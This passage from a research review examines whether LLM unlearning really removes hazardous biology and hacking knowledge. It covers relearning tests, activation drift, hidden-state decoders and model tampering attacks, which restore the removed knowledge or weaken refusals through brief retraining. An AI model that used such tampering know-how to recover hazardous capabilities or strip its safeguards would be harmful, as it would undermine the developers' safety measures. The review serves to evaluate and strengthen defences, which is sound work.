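| Training on random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1 / 80.8 | 0.4 / 65.3 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8 / 57.0 | 37.9 / 45.6 |

Gradient ascent caused a reversible collapse at the two lower rates and, at least in this test, an irreversible one at the highest. Accuracy after unlearning was not enough to distinguish the two kinds of collapse, because the model trained on random labels scored 0.1 and recovered completely, while a model that scored 0.0 recovered almost nothing. The NPO model lost about half its accuracy and recovered part of it, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories.

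These experiments measured accuracy instead of judging written replies. But after unlearning with gradient ascent, the models' perplexity was too large to record, and a model that predicts text this badly can hardly write coherent sentences.

The strongest evidence that a reversible collapse leaves abilities in place comes from tasks unrelated to the forget set. At the middle learning rate, gradient ascent cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6 to 0.0, and relearning on abstracts and code brought it back to 39.9. Such brief training on unrelated text could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch, so most of that ability must have survived in the weights. At the highest learning rate, the score stayed at zero even after relearning.

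Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in three other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Gradient ascent at a low learning rate reduced accuracy on the forget set to below 2%, and relearning restored it to at least the original level. After gradient ascent at about eight times that rate, relearning never raised accuracy above 4%.

"Irreversible" may be too strong for the second group. After Xu and colleagues used NPO at the highest learning rate to make Yi-6B forget only six batches, the model still scored 24.7 on mathematics. Relearning reduced this to 2.0, so the relearning itself evidently did damage. If it used the same high learning rate as the unlearning, as the labels in the paper suggest, a lower rate might have recovered more from the models that appeared to have lost everything.

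### How drift separated the two kinds of collapse

Xu and colleagues looked for a sign that would distinguish a reversible collapse before any relearning. They ran the same texts through the original and unlearned models and compared the activations at each layer. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. The measure of drift uses the two main directions:

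drift = average over layers of √(a² + b²)

where a and b are the distances that the average activation moved along each direction. In a model with two layers, for example, moves of (3, 4) and (0, 1) have lengths of 5 and 1, so the drift is 3.

After gradient ascent on Yi-6B, mean drift on the forget set was 11.5 at the middle learning rate and 133 at the highest, across four runs with the requests in different orders. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Relearning reduced the first mean to 1.4 but the second only to 105. Both models had collapsed before relearning, so drift provided information that their accuracy did not.

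The proposed explanation is that small weight changes can ruin a model's output while leaving its internal representations mostly intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, raising both numbers by 0.1 changes their product from 6 to 6.51, and only 0.01 of the increase comes from the interaction between the two changes. Raising both by 2 changes the product to 20, and the interaction accounts for 4 of the 14-point increase. A deep network has many more layers in which such interactions can build up. This gives an intuition for why recovery becomes harder, but doesn't prove that it becomes impossible.

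Drift has practical limits as a test. Developers already know the learning rate, which alone would have predicted which Yi-6B models recovered. The drift threshold for recovery also varies between models. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B recovered from a drift of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from a drift of 34. Drift can also rank two versions of the same model incorrectly. A Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent had a drift of 2.6 and regained 77.2% accuracy on the forget set, but one unlearned with NPO had a drift of 1.3 and regained only 43.6%. Drift is therefore most useful for comparing runs of one method on one model, after relearning tests have shown how drift relates to recovery in that setting.

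Membership inference, a common privacy test, was misleading in the same experiments. It uses a model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data. Here a score of 50 means that the test can't separate the forget set from the retain set. The original Yi-6B scored 70.8. The score fell to 26.1 after the irreversible collapse and rose to 74.5 after relearning, although the model's accuracy was still only 2.1%. The test detected that relearning had raised the probabilities of one set more than the other, which is weak evidence about whether the model had kept any usable knowledge.

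### Who could bring the knowledge out

Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without training. Gradient ascent had reduced a Yi-6B model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 0.00%. Storing its weights in 4 bits left accuracy at 0.00%, and three methods that changed only the prompt raised it to at most 0.03%. Relearning raised it to 78.2%.

Quantization partly restored forgotten text in experiments by Ranjan and colleagues, but their model was still coherent. In a model that has fully collapsed, rounding the weights is apparently too small a change to repair anything. Someone who can train such a model might still recover almost all of its knowledge, even though prompting alone would probably recover none.

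### Whether the test taught the answers again

Relearning on the forget set is a flawed test because the model may learn the material again instead of recovering it. This may have happened with several Yi-6B models, which ended with higher accuracy on the forget set than the original, up to 83.8% compared with 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve the model's representations, but a simpler explanation is that they had just trained the models on the test material.

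They also ran the relearning test with different kinds and amounts of text. The model again started at 0.0% accuracy on the forget set, and the table shows its accuracy on that set after training.

| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

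Unrelated text could not have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, so much of its ability to predict them must have been in the weights already. But predicting the words of an abstract mostly requires good English and some familiarity with scientific writing. A model that had never seen these abstracts would also get many of the words right, and the comparison doesn't include such a model. The last column is strong evidence that the collapsed model kept its general command of language, but much weaker evidence that it remembered specific documents, none of which were hazardous.

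#### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this flaw. They divided the facts to be forgotten into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts doesn't help anyone guess the others. For example, knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. If it could answer questions about the fifth group, it must have kept those facts, because the retraining had not included them.

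Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, including a filtered set of hazardous biology and hacking questions from WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

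That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 61.6%. It would then have regained about 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned one of the sets, a list of random names and birth years. It scored at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught little about the held-out facts.

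The second control checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was known to be present. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget them by training only the second half, which left what the first half had learned intact. Accuracy on the birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on a separate part of the list brought it back to 83%.

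These results mostly concern coherent models, but Deeb and Roger also tested much stronger RMU. At the strongest setting they describe, accuracy on general material fell to 25%, which is chance on four-option questions. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates of historical events. They could also often recover the facts when they left out the retain loss. Severe damage to a model therefore doesn't show that its knowledge is gone.

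A relearning test is easiest to interpret when it rules out the other reasons a score might rise:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The training taught the facts | Test on different, independent facts |
| The facts are easy to guess from the training data | Give the same training to a model that never learned them |
| The training only repaired general language ability | Compare with a repaired model that never saw the forget set |
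| The model can pick the right option but can't explain it | Judge written answers as well |

Suppose the same training raises a collapsed model's score on held-out facts from 25% to 60%, and raises the score of a model that never learned those facts from 25% to 30%. The training itself can account for about 5 points of the collapsed model's 35-point gain, and the other 30 presumably come from knowledge that was still in its weights.

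### Hazardous knowledge in models that can barely write

The most direct evidence about dangerous knowledge in broken models comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested whether it would return. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after the most effective of six tests that altered the model's weights or activations. Retraining in these tests used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The last column gives MT-Bench scores from before the tampering.

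| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |

The models unlearned with gradient difference and with tampering attack resistance (TAR) often failed to write fluent sentences, while the other three wrote nearly as well as the original model. TAR simulates an attacker's retraining, much as CTRAP does.

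The gradient-difference model would have looked very safe in an ordinary test, since it answered hazardous questions no better than guessing and could hardly hold a conversation. But it regained almost all of its hazardous knowledge after retraining that was too brief to have taught it such a wide range of biology. Since this benchmark is multiple choice, the result doesn't show that the retrained model could write usable instructions. But a broken model that still has the facts is a much better starting point for an attacker than a model that never had them.

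TAR was the only method that resisted brief retraining. Che and colleagues call this unremarkable because the TAR model was so poor at everything else. That seems fair, but the gradient difference model had also lost nearly all its fluency, and it still regained the hazardous knowledge. A model's fluency is therefore weak evidence of what its weights contain. Deeb and Roger also note that TAR's developers found a form of retraining that defeats it.

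### What coherent models keep

Models that still write well after unlearning usually keep much of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, and brief retraining removed more than 30 percentage points of protection from every method that hadn't ruined the model. For six of the eight, a single training step raised accuracy on the biology questions by more than 25 points.

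Experiments on the models' internals support the same conclusion. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) restored hazardous-biology accuracy to about its original level in coherent models unlearned with RMU, ELM and SimNPO. But the original model may have supplied that knowledge, and a test using the unlearned model alone recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for forgotten answers in the hidden states of unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a small decoder to produce answers from the hidden states for 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20%. When asked in which year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. They tested unlearning methods on invented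 biographies, news articles and hazardous biology, and most of the methods left more information in the hidden states than in the output.

RMU did better in an earlier test with a simpler probe and multiple-choice questions than it did here, where the decoder had to write the answer. A probe may therefore fail only because it is too weak, and its success doesn't prove that the model itself could use the information, since the decoder contributes to the answer.

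They also retrained the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. The table shows how closely the models reproduced the articles before and after retraining (higher is closer). The original model scored 56.3.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimization | 0.0 | 41.3 |
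| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Two of the models ended well above the original, so the retraining must have taught them some of the text. This was hard to avoid because the test articles included those used for retraining. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the models had kept, but it shows that near-perfect forgetting can disappear after a little training.

PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, trains the model so that even a well-trained decoder can't read the forgotten text from several of its layers. After retraining, the PARS model scored 35% lower than NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, the version designed to resist relearning. (The paper reports 61%, which doesn't match its own results.) The two models had about the same general knowledge, so the lower score is a real advantage, but the PARS model still regained nearly half of the original model's recall.

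#### Networks small enough to read

Nobody can yet read a fact directly from the weights of a large model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks simple enough to allow this. They trained each network to recognize several logical rules, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". These rules leave a visible pattern in the network's first layer. They then made the network forget one rule while keeping the others.

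After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognized the rule, but the pattern in its weights was almost unchanged, having moved by at most 0.002 on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no resemblance. Retraining on the forgotten rule restored it after a median of 7 passes through the data. Retraining only on the other rules restored it in 46% of cases, after a median of 37 passes. Subtracting a task vector also left the pattern nearly intact, and the rule came back even more often.

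Kodama and colleagues also found that when a network recovered a rule erased by a task vector, its weights moved almost entirely along the line between the erased network and the original one. Retraining on the other rules therefore tended to reverse the erasure, probably because the rules shared some weights.

The exception was distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data without the forgotten rule. The new network's pattern did not resemble the old one's, and the rule returned only after training on that rule alone. Distillation is closer to retraining from scratch than to editing, so it is not surprising that it removed more. These networks are far too simple to predict recovery rates in a language model, but they show that an edit can stop a network from using knowledge without changing the weights that store it.

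### When little comes back

Some models regained very little, including some that had not collapsed. The clearest example of a model that stayed coherent is in Sondej and Yang (2025), *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages representations that other facts also use. A model can stop saying that the capital of France is Paris because it has lost that fact or because its representation of the word "capital" is damaged. In their example, the update that unlearned this fact also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on almost any related text would repair what the two sentences share and so restore the fact about Paris.

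The argument would also explain reversible collapse. Gradient ascent damages the mechanisms a model uses to produce any text, and training on nearly any ordinary text can help restore them.

CIR removes the most common patterns from the activations and gradients before it computes each update, so the update affects mainly what is specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with hazardous biology and hacking questions, retraining the model on different facts from those they tested, as Deeb and Roger had done. They report that CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of circuit breakers, the best competing method, with about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. Circuit breakers had almost no lasting effect in this test, which inflates the ratio, so the model's low accuracy after 100 passes of retraining is better evidence for CIR.

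In 50 unlearning runs, they also found that forgetting usually lasted if it happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, and was usually reversible if it happened later. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so other models may need a different limit. Still, the pattern fits the results of Deeb and Roger, who allowed far more damage and could reverse nearly all the forgetting.

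On this evidence, the damage that developers sometimes accept to make a model forget is more often a sign that the forgetting won't last. This seems to reverse when the damage is extreme, since the most heavily damaged models in Xu and colleagues' experiments regained nothing, but those models were no longer useful.

The evidence from the other cases is weaker. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers resisted retraining on the list of random birth years, with recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. RMU's recovery rate was high even on this list. The model had learned those facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove. This suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts before unlearning, may exaggerate how well methods remove what a model learned in pretraining.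 The result also depends on a carefully constructed dataset. When an earlier version of the list accidentally repeated some names, retraining recovered the supposedly forgotten years.

Xu and colleagues say that combining gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights, caused "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse. In one run, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They also retrained the model only on unrelated text or part of the retain set, while in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of a model's accuracy. This combination has not been put through that harder test, so its forgetting may be no more lasting than in the other models.

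RMU at a high learning rate gave an intermediate result. It reduced Yi-6B's accuracy to 2.3% on the forget set and 5.1% on the retain set. Relearning then restored 87% of the original accuracy on the retain set but only 58% on the forget set. The collapse was largely reversible, but some of the forgetting remained after relearning. At lower learning rates, relearning restored almost all of the original accuracy.

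A failed relearning test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could store each fact in a different place, so recovering some facts would not reveal the rest. Their method also can't test skills such as programming, because a skill can't be divided into independent facts. JensUn's low recovery after retraining is encouraging, but it shows only that the retraining Singh and colleagues tried brought back little.

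### Unsafe behavior where the model stays coherent

There is less evidence on whether a collapsed model behaves unsafely when it does write coherently. The relearning studies measured what models knew, but did not count harmful replies among a collapsed model's coherent outputs.

Collapse can affect some kinds of prompt but not others. After 100 requests with NPO at the middle learning rate, Yi-6B's perplexity on the abstracts in the retain set rose from 7.8 to more than 1,000, but its mathematics score fell only from 39.6 to 37.5 and its score on common-sense questions barely changed. Similarly, a model that writes nonsense on the developer's safety prompts could still give clear and harmful answers to prompts worded differently.

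A model can also be both broken and unsafe, like the version of Llama-2 that König and colleagues tested. Pseudo-detoxification can then hide how unsafe the model's coherent replies still are.

Refusals are also learned behavior, and they are no harder to remove than knowledge. Che and colleagues tested eight working versions of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that every safety method remained vulnerable to changes in the model's weights or activations. Damage from safety training could plausibly weaken refusals too, leaving a model that keeps its knowledge but refuses fewer harmful requests. None of these experiments tested that directly in a collapsed model.

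Longer training brought unsafe behavior back in the CTRAP model that Zloczower and colleagues tested, and a developer can accidentally do the same when repairing a collapsed model. The natural repair is to train the model on ordinary text, but this is also a way to test whether a model can relearn forgotten material. When Xu and colleagues trained their collapsed model on the retain set, accuracy on the forgotten material rose from zero to 75.9%. After a repair, developers therefore need to rerun any safety tests that the model passed while it was collapsed.
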